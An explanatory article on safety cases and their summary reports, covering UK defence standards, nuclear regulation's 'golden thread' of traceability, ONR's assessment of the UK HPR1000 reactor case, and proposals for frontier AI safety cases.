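# Safety case summaries and their traceability to the underlying evidence

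## What a safety case is and why it needs a summary

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies write them for nuclear reactors, military aircraft, railway signalling, oil platforms and, recently, AI models. The full case for a complicated system is far too long for the people who must approve it to read, so someone condenses it into a summary report, and approval often depends on that report. Traceability means that a reader can start from a sentence in the summary and find the exact calculation, test result or record that should support it.

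*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, manufacturers traditionally showed that a design was safe by showing that it followed the rules for designs of its kind. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this method because the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable, and the reader presumes the system unsafe until the argument succeeds. Proof that the engineers followed a standard or used the best available tests is not enough by itself.

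Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that there is little empirical evidence for their effectiveness. Most practitioners believe in them, but that belief is weaker support than empirical evidence would be.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases* (2026), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the company must show to be true with appropriate confidence. Evidence is the facts that substantiate the claim. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, along with any assumptions and limits.

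One example of a claim that ONR gives is that nuclear fuel stays intact, in normal operation and in anticipated faults, as a barrier against the release of fission products (the radioactive atoms that the chain reaction leaves behind). The guide does not give an argument for this claim, but a simplified one could run as follows. Reactor fuel sits inside sealed metal tubes, which hold the fission products in as long as they do not get too hot or stretch too far. The cooling and shutdown systems keep every tube within those limits, in normal operation and in each fault on the company's list, so the barrier stays intact.

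Each of those steps needs supporting evidence. This would include calculations of the fuel temperature in each fault, reports showing that the computer code behind the calculations predicts real measurements, laboratory tests on the tubes, and records of how similar fuel has behaved in service. Where an operator has to press a button in time, it would also include data on how reliably people do so.

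Outsiders tend to overlook the argument. Excellent test results are not a safety case until someone explains why they matter for this reactor and why they are enough. Claims can also support other claims. The fuel claim helps to support the larger claim that the reactor is safe to run, and depends on smaller claims about pumps, valves and instruments. ONR does not require any particular diagram or even this vocabulary, but its inspectors look for a logical trail from the company's claims to the facts.

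A safety case also changes over the life of the system. At the early design stage, ONR expects mostly intentions, principles and claims. It expects fully developed arguments and evidence only by the time the plant operates. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, calls claims that the evidence does not yet support "aspirational claims". A summary can therefore be faithful to a case that is still largely unsupported by evidence. The reader needs to know which stage the case has reached and what its open items are, meaning the hazards, questions and work still unresolved when someone signs the summary.

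### Layers of documents and their readers

Large safety cases consist of many documents, which ONR describes as typically arranged in layers. The top layer is an overall safety report, also called the head document. It sets out the main claims and the high-level arguments for them, describes the plant, and summarises the hazards, the safety measures and the remaining risk. Reports on individual facilities or activities may come next, followed by more detailed documents on the plant's design, construction and operation. The bottom layer contains the evidence: analysis reports, experimental data, maintenance and training records, and checks on the computer codes.

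ONR uses the term "safety case" for all of the documentation, but also for any part of it that a company submits to the regulator, and it notes that companies differ over which documents they count. It is clearer to keep "safety case" for the whole and "summary report" for any document that condenses it. British defence calls the condensed version a "safety case report", and SCSC describes an "assurance case report", a concise summary of the argument that directs the reader to the full material.

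The layers exist because different readers need different information. A control-room operator needs the temperature limit and the action to take when an alarm sounds. A manager deciding whether to restart the plant needs to know how large the remaining risk is and what is still unresolved. An inspector must be able to trace any claim to the calculation behind it. SCSC also includes members of the public among the people a case may have to address. Someone who lives near a reactor has a legitimate interest in the conclusion but little use for a validation report on a computer code.

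The length of safety cases makes the matter worse. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, an account of a June 2026 meeting of around 30 senior practitioners and regulators, reports that offshore safety cases run to between 400 and 800 pages and that very few of the workers they exist to protect will ever read one. The claim about workers is based on practitioners' judgement rather than a survey, but it is plausible. The account describes Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, as a better model because it presents its supporting material at three depths for three audiences. When the developer Anthropic sketched some possible safety cases for AI systems in 2024, it warned that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long".

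A safety case therefore needs a summary, and a good one leaves out most of the case, because repeating everything would recreate the problem the summary is meant to solve. ONR lists excessive detail in the head document among the symptoms of a poor safety case. But the person who chooses what to omit is rarely neutral.

### The trouble with relying on the summary

ONR expects the overall safety report to make sense on its own. This is sensible, and it implies that some people will read nothing else. Safety cases inform major yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a plant, license it or put a system into service. In the usual sequence, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer produces the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, who may be a board of directors or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator also reviews the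 case. When it doesn't, the decision-makers are further from the evidence than the developer or the reviewer.

The organisation that produces a safety case usually wants approval, with a licence, a contract or a release date in view. ONR's guide reprints a list of failings by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006. The list includes the tendency of safety cases written purely for compliance to give the answer that the customer or designer wants. Haddon-Cave (2017) later described the Nimrod case as a large amount of paper declaring safe an aircraft that manifestly was not. ONR's own experience in the nuclear industry suggests that the problem extends beyond this one aircraft. Its symptoms of a poor case include a "good news culture", in which authors assume safety from the start and play down areas of difficulty.

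This can happen without anybody lying. The fuel claim is again an example. It is limited to normal operation and anticipated faults, and a stated limit like this is called a qualifier. If a writer short of space cuts the sentence to "the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier", the claim also covers severe accidents, for which nobody did the calculations. It is now an overstatement, a claim broader than the underlying evidence supports. An engineer who knows the case will mentally restore the missing words without noticing that they are gone, but a board member has no way to do so.

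Most readers cannot catch this kind of slip. Some have no access to the supporting documents, others have no time to read them, and many could not judge a thermal calculation even with access to it. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of safety case "traps" ONR also reprints, complained that even where skilled people are available to write a safety case, the skills needed to challenge its assumptions are too often missing.

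An independent reviewer, someone outside the team that wrote the summary, can read the safety case on behalf of everyone else, but this is a limited safeguard. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who argue that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, since an adequate case is very difficult to produce and to review well. Checking the case also does not establish that the summary represents it accurately, and the board receives the summary.

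### Safety cases for frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models in existence. When a developer releases one, it commonly publishes a system card, which reports the model's testing and safety assessment. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that the evidence most critical to the release decision can remain inside the company. Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for these models in 2024, largely because AI changes too quickly for detailed fixed rules. Under their proposal, a developer could use whatever methods suit the system, as long as it argued openly from the results that the system is safe enough. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that making a safety case puts researchers in the frame of arguing that a model is safe,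 under pressure to make the company look good, when the company would very likely carry on even if the argument failed. He would prefer risk reports, which collect the strongest evidence on both sides. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones.

Greenblatt's worry about motive applies to any summary a company writes about its own product. He concedes that the pressure to downplay concerns could still be strong in risk reports. Joshua Clymer, an early proponent of AI safety cases, expects the opposite effect on researchers. In answers to questions for *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, he said that most of the value of safety cases would come from clearer thinking among the people who write them. Both effects are plausible, but neither man offers measurements.

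Safety cases are very new in AI, whereas British nuclear operators have had about sixty years to work out theirs. In late September 2026, OpenAI still described safety cases as "an aspirational north star", in a post quoted by The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and acknowledged that it was difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

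Feakins and colleagues think that the AI version has also lost part of the original method, because it relies mostly on what tests find at the point of release. In aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and the final tests are one step among many. A case assembled at the end risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. If they are right, the records of those earlier decisions may never have entered the case, so a summary could not be traced back to them. A system card may even summarise a collection of tests and judgements that was never developed into a finished safety case.

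### What a reader of a summary has to ask

Anyone who has to act on a summary report, whether of a reactor or of an AI model, needs to know whether it condenses a full safety case that exists elsewhere or is the only connected account of the system's safety that anyone has written. They also need to know how its statements are tied to the underlying evidence, usually by trace links, which are recorded connections from a statement to the exact item that should support it. Finally, they need to know what stops the author from claiming too much, because a sentence can be linked to exactly the right test report and still be too strong.

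## The safety case and the safety case report in defence standards

British defence distinguishes a safety case from a safety case report, which summarises it. Contractors that supply the Ministry of Defence with ships, vehicles, aircraft or services follow Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry's safety management requirements, when their contract calls for it. Under the standard, they build up a safety case over the life of the contract and deliver a safety case report at agreed points. People easily confuse the two, and some of the Ministry's own publications have used one name for both.

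### The two definitions

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), the fourth issue of the standard, defines both terms. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, which must show in a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" way that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular environment. A safety case report condenses that argument and its evidence, and also records how far the contractor has got with the safety programme.

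Under the first definition, the safety case is an argument supported by evidence. The contractor has to show that the evidence is sufficient, and the argument has to match the risk, complexity and unfamiliarity of the system. The Ministry also wants the evidence to be diverse, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. It does not define "compelling", "comprehensible" and "valid", but they are clearly separate tests, since a well-written argument can be compelling without being valid.

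The rest of the definition limits the claim. A "system" can include people, procedures and software as well as equipment, so the safety of a vehicle may depend partly on how well the army trains its drivers. "Safe" means that someone has demonstrated that the risk is tolerable or better and is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the Ministry counts lost military capability as a cost. The system must also meet any fixed safety rules that apply to it. The conclusion holds only for a stated use in a stated environment. A truck that is safe on British roads may not be safe in a desert with added armour, and the contractor would have to make a separate safety argument for that use.

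The second definition describes a document, the safety case report, which has to cover the arguments as well as the evidence. Because the report is a summary, it should contain no safety argument that is missing from the case, since a reader would have nothing in the case to check it against. The last phrase of the definition also makes it a progress report. The safety programme is the part of the contractor's plan that sets out the timescales and milestones for safety work, so the report has to show which work the contractor has finished and which is late.

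Elsewhere in the 2007 issue, the Ministry of Defence describes the report as a summary of the case "at a particular instant in time". The report does not reflect later changes to the case. It also has to assure the Duty Holder, the person in the Ministry with specific responsibilities for the system's safety, that the contractor is managing safety effectively. It must also point out the areas of risk that need management attention.

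### From 1996 to the current issue

The Ministry of Defence has not always distinguished the safety case from the safety case report. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (1996), the second issue of the standard, replaced an interim one from 1991. While the second issue was in force, two other Ministry publications, both quoted in Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), described the safety case differently. The ship safety handbook described it as a structured set of documentation, and the standard for safety-critical software described it as a reasoned justification based on objective evidence. A contractor could produce either the documentation or the argument without the other. Kelly observed that the ship handbook, as was common, used the same name for the case and the documents that present it.

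The third issue came out in December 2004 as an interim standard. The Ministry published the fourth in June 2007 to clarify the text and drop the interim label, which suggests that contractors had been working with much the same distinction since 2004.

Later issues introduced more kinds of summary and caused new confusion. In a bulletin on its review of the standard, the Ministry of Defence (2015) listed the naming of the "Information Set Summary" and the "Command Summary" among the matters it was considering. Duane Kritzinger, a consultant, lists both among the eight safety deliverables in the guidance to an earlier issue. A contractor who saw only these names might reasonably have wondered whether the new summaries had replaced the safety case report.

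Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the eighth and most recent issue, has separate clauses for the Information Set Safety Summary (as it is now called), the safety case and safety case reports. The Ministry also changed "should" to "shall" throughout the requirements to remove commercial ambiguity. A contractor can now depart from a requirement only by agreeing the change with the Ministry, which the standard calls tailoring.

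According to the guidance in Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the Information Set Safety Summary extracts what another engineer needs to fit a product safely into something larger. The full information set is everything the contractor produces in support of the product, which is far too much to send to everyone. For an off-the-shelf winch, the Ministry's example, the summary would cover the danger of trapped hands, the ways the winch can lock or stick, and its load limits. Whether the winch is safe enough depends on its use, such as lowering a lifeboat or transferring supplies at sea. The lifeboat system would therefore have the safety case report, with the winch's summary among its supporting documents.

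A command summary is for the person who manages the risk once the equipment is in service, and it draws on the safety case report, which is itself a summary. The safety case report has kept its 2007 purpose, except that the guidance now ties it to "a given period of time" as well as to an application and an environment. A contract may require the safety case report, the Information Set Safety Summary or both. The Ministry of Defence's policy document *JSP815 Element 7* (September 2026) still lists safety case reports among the deliverables that projects align with their approval points.

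### What goes into the report

Project teams get their detailed instructions from a procedure called SMP12. The current version, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), repeats both 2007 definitions and includes a template for the report. The template is almost the same as the one in the Ministry of Defence's *Typical Content of a Safety Case Report* (2007).

The report opens with an executive summary that recommends whether the project should go on to its next milestone. It then describes the system briefly, with enough detail to show where the safety case begins and ends. It then lists the assumptions, such as how many people will operate the equipment, how well trained they will be and how long it will stay in service. A section on progress compares the completed work with the programme and identifies any hazards found since the last report.

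The central section summarises the argument and evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, or will meet them. Most of the open items also belong here. The author must name any requirement the system is unlikely to meet, any unfinished action to reduce a risk and the organisation responsible for it, and the risk that will remain. The Ministry also asks for counter-evidence, which is anything that might invalidate the safety case, and for what the project has done about it. This is probably the most useful item in the template, though it is a lot to ask of a contractor who wants approval.

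The safety case report has a separate section for operators on the limits of safe use. It also includes the independent safety auditor's formal report, if the project has an auditor, and ends with an overall assessment of safety, recommendations and a list of key references. The 2007 guide made the appendices optional, but in the 2024 version they "will include" calculations, analyses, diagrams of the argument and sheets from the hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what people have done about it. The Ministry still lets projects adapt the template to their needs.

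The rules cover traceability more fully for the safety case than for the safety case report. In the 2007 standard, the Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to record in the safety case all the data, assumptions, judgements and calculations behind its risk estimates, so that someone else can reconstruct them. The contractor must also be able to trace each safety requirement to its source. The clauses on the report contain no equivalent requirement, and the only related item in the SMP12 template is a list of key documents. An author could follow the template without showing which document supports which sentence.

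If the contractor cannot show that the system is safe enough, the Ministry of Defence expects the safety case report to identify the shortfalls and state clearly that the system is not adequately safe. The Duty Holder then decides whether to use the system anyway. A project may also pass a milestone with caveats, such as temporary limits on use while evidence is missing. Under SMP12, the project should consider how the people affected will learn of the caveats, who will enforce them and whether they could interact dangerously.

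A large project typically produces a safety case report at ten points, from the first business case to disposal, and the report's purpose changes. An early report may show only that the team understands the safety requirements and has a strategy for meeting them. Later reports may support a particular trial or the equipment's entry into service. They all have the same title, so the reader has to look inside to find out what the author is claiming.

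### Who reviews and signs it

Officials sign the report because, according to the Ministry of Defence, nobody can approve the body of evidence itself. SMP12 does not explain why, but the likely reason is that officials need a fixed document to sign. The evidence keeps growing and is held in several places, some of them outside the Ministry.

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007), the earlier version of SMP12, gives an example of the review process. Not every project needs every step, and the order can vary.

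| Who | What they do | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders and subject experts | Agree | The report fairly represents the situation, as far as they know |
| Independent safety auditor | Reviews the process | The project followed its safety process |
| Independent safety assessor | Reviews the results | The results are reasonable |
| Official with delegated safety responsibility | Authorises | The report may go out, and the official accepts responsibility |
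| Safety authority without a veto | Endorses | The report meets policy and good practice |
| Safety regulator | Approves the activity | The activity may go ahead |

Under the wording of the first row, someone who agrees to a report vouches for it only within the limits of their own knowledge. An expert on engines can therefore honestly agree to a report whose section on software is wrong. The auditor and the assessor come closest to checking the report against the material it summarises, but the assessor judges whether the results are reasonable, which is a looser test than checking each statement against its source.

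Some parts of the process preserve objections for later readers. When a report supports a major milestone, the project's safety committee reviews it before the responsible official authorises it, and the committee's observations become part of the report. In the 2024 version, the Ministry of Defence also requires an official who rejects independent specialist advice to record why, with evidence.

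When a project seeks approval of its outline or full business case, the submission contains a short summary of the safety case report. The officials who scrutinise the business case do not examine the report itself. Since the report is already a summary of the evidence, they learn of an open item only if both summaries include it.

### The argument, the diagram and the document

Kelly's 2003 paper contains the clearest account of how a safety case differs from a document. The term can mean the reasoning, in which case asking whether a system has a safety case means asking whether it is acceptably safe, or it can mean a physical object. Kelly warned that a company can have a document called the Safety Case but no safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument. He had reviewed a number of cases with hundreds of pages of fault analysis but little explanation of how it related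 to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. He drew on his own experience, which he had checked with other practitioners, and gave no figure for how often this happened.

Military aviation has adopted the distinction between the safety case and the safety case report. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines the case as the whole argument with all its supporting material, including test reports and design information, and the report as the document that summarises the main parts and refers the reader to the rest. The Authority had found that too many aircraft safety cases were stores of evidence with no coherent argument linking the evidence to the claim it was meant to support. It also complains that people in the field have used the term "safety case" inconsistently, and it repeats Kelly's warning that the mere existence of documents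 can give false reassurance.

The Authority refuses to supply a template for the safety case, because people could fill one in with little critical analysis. SMP12 does provide a template for the safety case report. The two policies are compatible because every project can summarise its safety case under the same headings, but the argument itself requires thought about the specific system, such as a helicopter that lands on ships.

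Many safety cases also contain a diagram of the argument. The most common British method is Goal Structuring Notation, in which boxes for claims branch down through smaller claims to boxes for evidence. In Kelly's example, for the controls of an industrial press, the top box contains the claim that the control logic is free of faults, and the bottom boxes refer to a fault analysis and test results.

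Habli and Kelly (2007), in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases*, distinguish this diagram from both the case and the report. For them the safety case is the reasoning about how the system is acceptably safe. The diagram is a depiction that people hope mirrors this reasoning, and the report can usefully explain the diagram's concepts in more detail. Any of the three can fail to match the others. They warn that a structured diagram can create the illusion of a strong case. This is plausible, because a box marked "test results" looks the same whether the tests were thorough or weak. Some authors put the diagram at the front of the report as an executive summary, where it may be the only part a hurried reader studies.

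### Three reports on one lifeboat

Suppose a contractor supplies the equipment that lowers a lifeboat from a warship. Its report is well written and has a neat diagram. The diagram cites a series of sea trials to support the claim that the winch brake will hold a full boat in rough seas, but the contractor cancelled those trials to save time. In Kelly's terms, the contractor has a report but no case for the brake. Better writing would make matters worse, since the report would convince more people. The only way to find the problem is to ask for the trial results.

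Suppose the lifeboat trials went well but the report is muddled. Kelly reprints a passage of this kind from a real industrial safety case. In it, a string of cross-references obscures the fact that one hazard will need operating limits while engineers gather more data to determine the extent of the problem. A busy reader could easily miss this important open item. A reader with only the report also cannot tell whether the lifeboat engineers have a sound argument and described it badly, or whether nobody worked one out. In the first case, they can rewrite the report without running new tests. In the second, the project has evidence but no safety case, however good the trials were.

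The report can also be clear and accurate when the official signs it but become outdated when the ship changes, for example when the navy fits a heavier lifeboat. The report still accurately summarises the safety case as it stood at signing, but that case no longer matches the ship. Under SMP12, a project should revise the safety case after a modification that affects safety, a new role for the equipment, or new information from an accident. However, the list of occasions for a new report includes only "significant" changes to the design or its use, so several smaller changes could accumulate while the latest signed report still describes the earlier design. Kelly advises authors to make clear which version of the system they are discussing, which at least gives readers a chance to notice the mismatch.

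### Does the distinction make things worse?

When the report is separate from the case, busy people will treat the short, dated and signed report as the safety case. The Ministry's own procedures encourage this. SMP12 describes safety case reports as the physical outputs of the safety case. Contracts specify when the reports are due, officials sign them, and milestones depend on them. Even the Ministry's tool for judging the maturity of a safety case, which is compulsory for large and complex systems, uses the delivered report. A contractor with limited time has good reason to spend it on the report, because that is what everyone will look at.

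Abolishing the distinction between the safety case and the safety case report would not end the habit. Complex systems need a summary, so somebody will write one whatever the standard calls it. If the Ministry dropped the term "safety case report", people would call the summary the safety case, as the old ship handbook did. Having two names at least lets a reviewer accept that a report is excellent and still ask to see the case.

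How often reviewers do this is unknown. Evidence on safety cases is scarce in general, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) also note, so the effect of distinguishing the safety case from its report is unlikely to be measured. Under SMP12, projects should keep challenging the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life and try to refute them, which nobody can do from the report alone. The independent safety auditor is best placed to check the evidence and arguments behind the report, but the 2007 standard let the Ministry choose whether to have one, and the current SMP12 still refers to the auditor "if appointed".

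## The golden thread in nuclear safety cases

The Ministry of Defence's template offers little more than a list of key documents to connect a safety case report with its evidence. ONR expects more of the nuclear industry. A reader should be able to understand the top document of a nuclear safety case on its own and trace its statements down to the evidence. Inspectors often call this trail the "golden thread". ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Cross-cutting Topics for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) records one inspector's attempt to follow the thread through the safety case for a new reactor, including where it broke.

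### The head document and the layers below it

In June 2026, ONR's technical assessment guide on safety cases (TAG-001) replaced two older guides, TAG-051 on the content of safety cases and TAG-050 on their periodic review.

In TAG-001, ONR suggests that the claims in the head document, the top layer of the case, may divide into "legs", such as sound design, sound construction and sound operation. Each leg rests on different evidence. A calculation can show that a pump of a given size would cool the reactor, but it takes construction records to show that the builders installed that pump and maintenance records to show that it still works. ONR leaves the exact structure to the company.

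The head document must make sense on its own and also be the main way into the rest of the case, with clear signposts. These demands conflict. To stand alone, the document has to repeat facts from the lower documents, such as the main hazards and the size of the remaining risk, and somebody has to correct each repeated fact whenever the original changes. A head document that mostly points elsewhere avoids this problem, but its reader learns very little without opening many other files.

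The same conflict exists within single sentences. "The emergency cooling system copes with every pipe break we have analysed" is easy to read, but to check it, a reader needs the list of breaks, the analysis of each one and the design version the analysts used. Including all of that would make the sentence hard to read, so authors usually give a numbered reference instead. The reference only helps if it points to the right part of the right version of a document that the reader can obtain.

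ONR lists symptoms of both kinds of failure. It labels too much detail in the head document "poor summarising". This happens when an author tries to make the document self-sufficient by including everything. Other symptoms concern the signposts. The trail from claims to evidence may be ambiguous or inconsistent, or the case may consist of many documents that do not work together. Sometimes all the expected parts appear to be there, but no "route map" shows how they fit together. Both failures can easily occur at once, when a head document is very long and still does not direct readers to the evidence.

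A safety case can also cite a document where it should give an argument. One of the traps Kelly lists is a case that claims every identified hazard has been acceptably mitigated and simply refers the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward.

ONR normally expects a periodic review at least every ten years. The review's final report is usually an overview of many separate reviews, so under the guide the company should complete it after them. If the overview came first, the people doing the separate reviews would be under some pressure to agree with it.

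### Where to put the weaknesses

In TAG-001, ONR expects a safety case to clearly identify any weaknesses in the design and in the safety case itself, anything the company has done or could have done about them, and its plans for outstanding safety issues. One symptom of a poor safety case is that the author defers easily fixed problems to a "forward action plan" with uncertain dates.

TAG-001 does not specify where in the case the weaknesses should appear. The obvious place is the summary or main conclusions of the head document. However, ONR's list of that document's usual contents includes the remaining risk and the legal position and omits the weaknesses.

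Remaining risk is different from a weakness in the evidence. A company might calculate that a certain accident is extremely unlikely, using a computer code that nobody has tested well for that kind of accident. The low figure is the remaining risk, and the poorly tested code is the weakness. A director who sees only the figure cannot tell that it is less reliable than the one beside it. If the company explains the problem clearly on page 60 of a supporting report, it has arguably followed the guide, but that doesn't help the director.

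Inspectors judge safety cases against a higher-level document, the Safety Assessment Principles. Under the 2014 edition, quoted in ONR's TAG-051, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a case should be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". The new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), replaces that wording with nine qualities. One is "balanced", meaning that the case recognises its strengths, weaknesses, optimism, conservatism and uncertainty. A separate principle requires the case to identify areas of uncertainty.

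ONR therefore still expects companies to acknowledge weaknesses, at least for now. The 2026 edition is a consultation draft, marked "Issue: 0", and TAG-001 still cites the 2014 edition as revised in 2020. ONR may change the draft's wording before adopting it.

### What inspectors mean by the golden thread

In the 2022 reactor assessment, ONR's inspector describes the golden thread as the link from the safety analysis to the plant's design and operational controls. This goes further than tracing claims to evidence. A company also has to build and run the reactor that the evidence describes.

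Suppose a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. Many reactors have accumulators, which are tanks of water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor when its own pressure drops. The analysts calculate that the fuel stays cool enough if the tanks hold a certain volume of water at a certain pressure. The engineer who specifies the tanks, the manager who writes the operating rules and the technician who checks the gauges all need those two numbers. If any of them has the wrong number, the fuel can overheat even if the calculation is correct. The thread must also lead from the limits back to the analysis, so that a maintenance manager who wants to relax the pressure limit can find out which analysis depends on it.

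ONR does not use the phrase "golden thread" in TAG-001. It writes there of a "trail" from claims through arguments to evidence, as it does in the draft Principles and in a passage from the 2014 edition that TAG-051 reproduces. Even in the 2022 assessment, the inspector uses "golden thread" inconsistently, sometimes meaning only the trail from claims to evidence. Anyone told that a case has a sound golden thread should ask which meaning the speaker intends, because a company could support every claim with good evidence and still lose an important limit before it reaches the control room.

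Outside the nuclear industry, "golden thread" more often refers to information about buildings. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, Judith Hackitt's review for the government recommended a golden thread of information about high-rise residential buildings. The Building Safety Act 2022 and its regulations require the people responsible for such buildings in England to keep this information digitally. It consists of current records of a building's design, construction and management, whereas the nuclear golden thread is a set of connections between documents. Good record-keeping is necessary for those connections but does not create them.

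### The UK HPR1000 safety case

The UK HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor based on a Chinese design. A British company, General Nuclear System, took it through ONR's Generic Design Assessment on behalf of China General Nuclear (CGN), the French company EDF and a third partner. In this process, ONR examines a design before anyone has a licence to build it on a particular site. The assessment began in 2017 and moved from the claims to the arguments to the evidence. Any future operator of the reactor would inherit the safety case from the designers and need to navigate it.

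The first formal warning was ONR's *Development of a Suitable and Sufficient Safety Case* (2018), a regulatory observation dated 3 September. ONR could not tell how the documents fitted into a hierarchy or would interact, and it saw no sign that anyone had enough authority over the writing. It described the work as "reactive, rather than proactive". The applicant had to supply a strategy, a delivery programme, a suitable organisation, and a method for capturing the assumptions, requirements and commitments in the case so that a future operator would receive them.

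The applicant produced an overall strategy and a separate one for each technical discipline. Until then, ONR had not known which documents it would receive. The applicant also gave ONR a list of every document in the case, including those it did not plan to submit, so inspectors could ask for supporting material they might not otherwise have known about.

The inspector's main complaint was that the strategy documents did not explain how the case's structure would allow anyone to demonstrate the golden thread. The applicant added a high-level description of how the documents would fit its understanding of the thread, which the inspector accepted as useful.

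At the start of the final stage, ONR's team checked the case against eighteen criteria. Most chapters of the head document, the Pre-construction Safety Report, lacked a clear enough trail from claims to evidence, and some did not identify the assumptions and limits that builders and operators would have to respect. The applicant gave the authors more training, brought in British suppliers and paid a contractor to check a draft independently. Most inspectors then reported improvements, but the assessment does not measure how large they were.

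The applicant's log of its commitments to ONR was also hard to follow. The applicant closed each entry when it considered the matter settled, but it closed some wrongly, and the log did not show where in the safety case it had made the promised changes. Commitments that it had deferred until after the assessment were still open and appeared only in the log. The head document did not cite the log, so a reader could not trace them from there.

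The applicant fixed this by recording which documents had changed and by moving the deferred promises into a list that the head document cites. It then checked all the promises from the final stage and a tenth of the earlier ones, and found them all in the safety case.

### Tracing ten examples

Requirements were harder to trace than promises. An independent review commissioned by the applicant found that CGN's usual methods gave no way to trace a single requirement forwards and backwards through its life. A future owner might have struggled to understand why a piece of equipment had to meet a particular standard.

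The applicant's solution was a system of codes. In the code RIS-FFR-07-M41, RIS is the safety injection system, which supplies the reactor with water in an emergency. FFR marks a requirement from fault analysis, 07 is a serial number, and M41 is the control mode. Together they identify low-pressure water injection into a pipe that leads to the reactor. Anyone who finds the code in a test programme can search for it in the design documents. Summary tables called schedules connect the codes across disciplines.

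The inspector approved of the idea but noted that the codes require a lot of administrative work and could create errors. The applicant also started late and applied the system retrospectively to part of the case, and many requirements never received a code.

To test the system, the inspector and the applicant agreed on ten examples, and the inspector chose specific requirements within them. The exercise assessed only whether a reader could find and follow the requirements. Other specialists judged whether they were technically right.

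| Example | What the inspector could follow | Where the trail failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety injection system, full set of requirements | Accumulator injection, through the design documents and into the test documents | The analysis contained no codes, and one short code covered several functions |
| 2. Cooling functions of the same system | The requirement from its schedule to the equipment | Groups of functions made specific requirements hard to identify |
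| 3. Cleaning of the fuel pool water | The purification requirement | Operational information was thin |
| 4. Human actions on the safety injection system | Nothing specific | The documents contained only general requirements, and assumptions had no codes |
| 5. Construction of the fuel pool liner | Construction requirements, with a guide to the civil engineering documents | The requirements had no codes |
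| 6. Radiation shielding in the fuel building | Wall requirements back to the shielding report | The shielding report did not refer to the civil engineering documents |
| 7. Inspection and leak detection | A general need to detect leaks | The inspector could not find the allowable leak rate for the fuel pool |
| 8. Failure of high-energy pipes | The requirement in both directions | No significant break |
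| 9. Aircraft impact | The requirement in both directions for one source report | A second source report contained no codes |
| 10. Temperature and pressure in the fuel pool | The requirement in one direction, with a special route map | Links between documents were missing, and assumptions were untraceable |

Tracing worked well within the documents that used the codes, but it usually broke down at the safety analysis. In most of the examples, the requirement came from an analysis report that had no codes and did not refer to the design documents. The inspector could trace from the design to the analysis but not from the analysis to the design, so an analyst who revised the calculation would have no list of the equipment that depended on it. This gap is serious because the golden thread is supposed to start with the analysis.

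Assumptions were harder to trace. The applicant's procedure counted them as requirements, but the inspector found no example where the applicant had treated one that way. Following an assumption required in-depth knowledge of the whole safety case, which a new operator would not have.

A correction to the documents on the accumulators introduced a new inconsistency. The code RIS-FFR-02 covered several functions, including control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat and, by mistake, filtration. When the inspector queried this, the applicant removed the ambiguity but also deleted heat removal, which other reports still included. The analysis cited for this code did not give the volume or pressure of the tanks, so a reader could not find those figures by following the reference.

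The report on operating limits at first lacked links to the wider safety case. After a query, the applicant added them and worked through an example that connected the fault analysis to an operating rule for the safety injection system.

The results for the ten examples probably make the rest of the case look easier to trace than it is. The applicant knew the examples in advance and wrote a route map for each one, and the inspector could trace some requirements only with the map. Nobody can write a map for every requirement in a reactor. The inspector's alternative was for each document to contain enough references for readers to work out their own route.

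### What ONR left to the operator

*Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-UKHPR1000-0004* (2021), a letter from ONR dated 9 November, ended the formal process that ONR had begun in 2018 and confirmed that the applicant had submitted the information it had promised. In the assessment two months later, ONR judged the tracing arrangements adequate for a generic design but raised four formal findings about them for a future licence holder to resolve.

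The licence holder would have to extend the process to everything that could affect a safety function, including human actions and inspections. It would also have to make the links work in both directions, define each function in enough detail to follow it, improve the written procedure, and add checks that the documents agree with one another.

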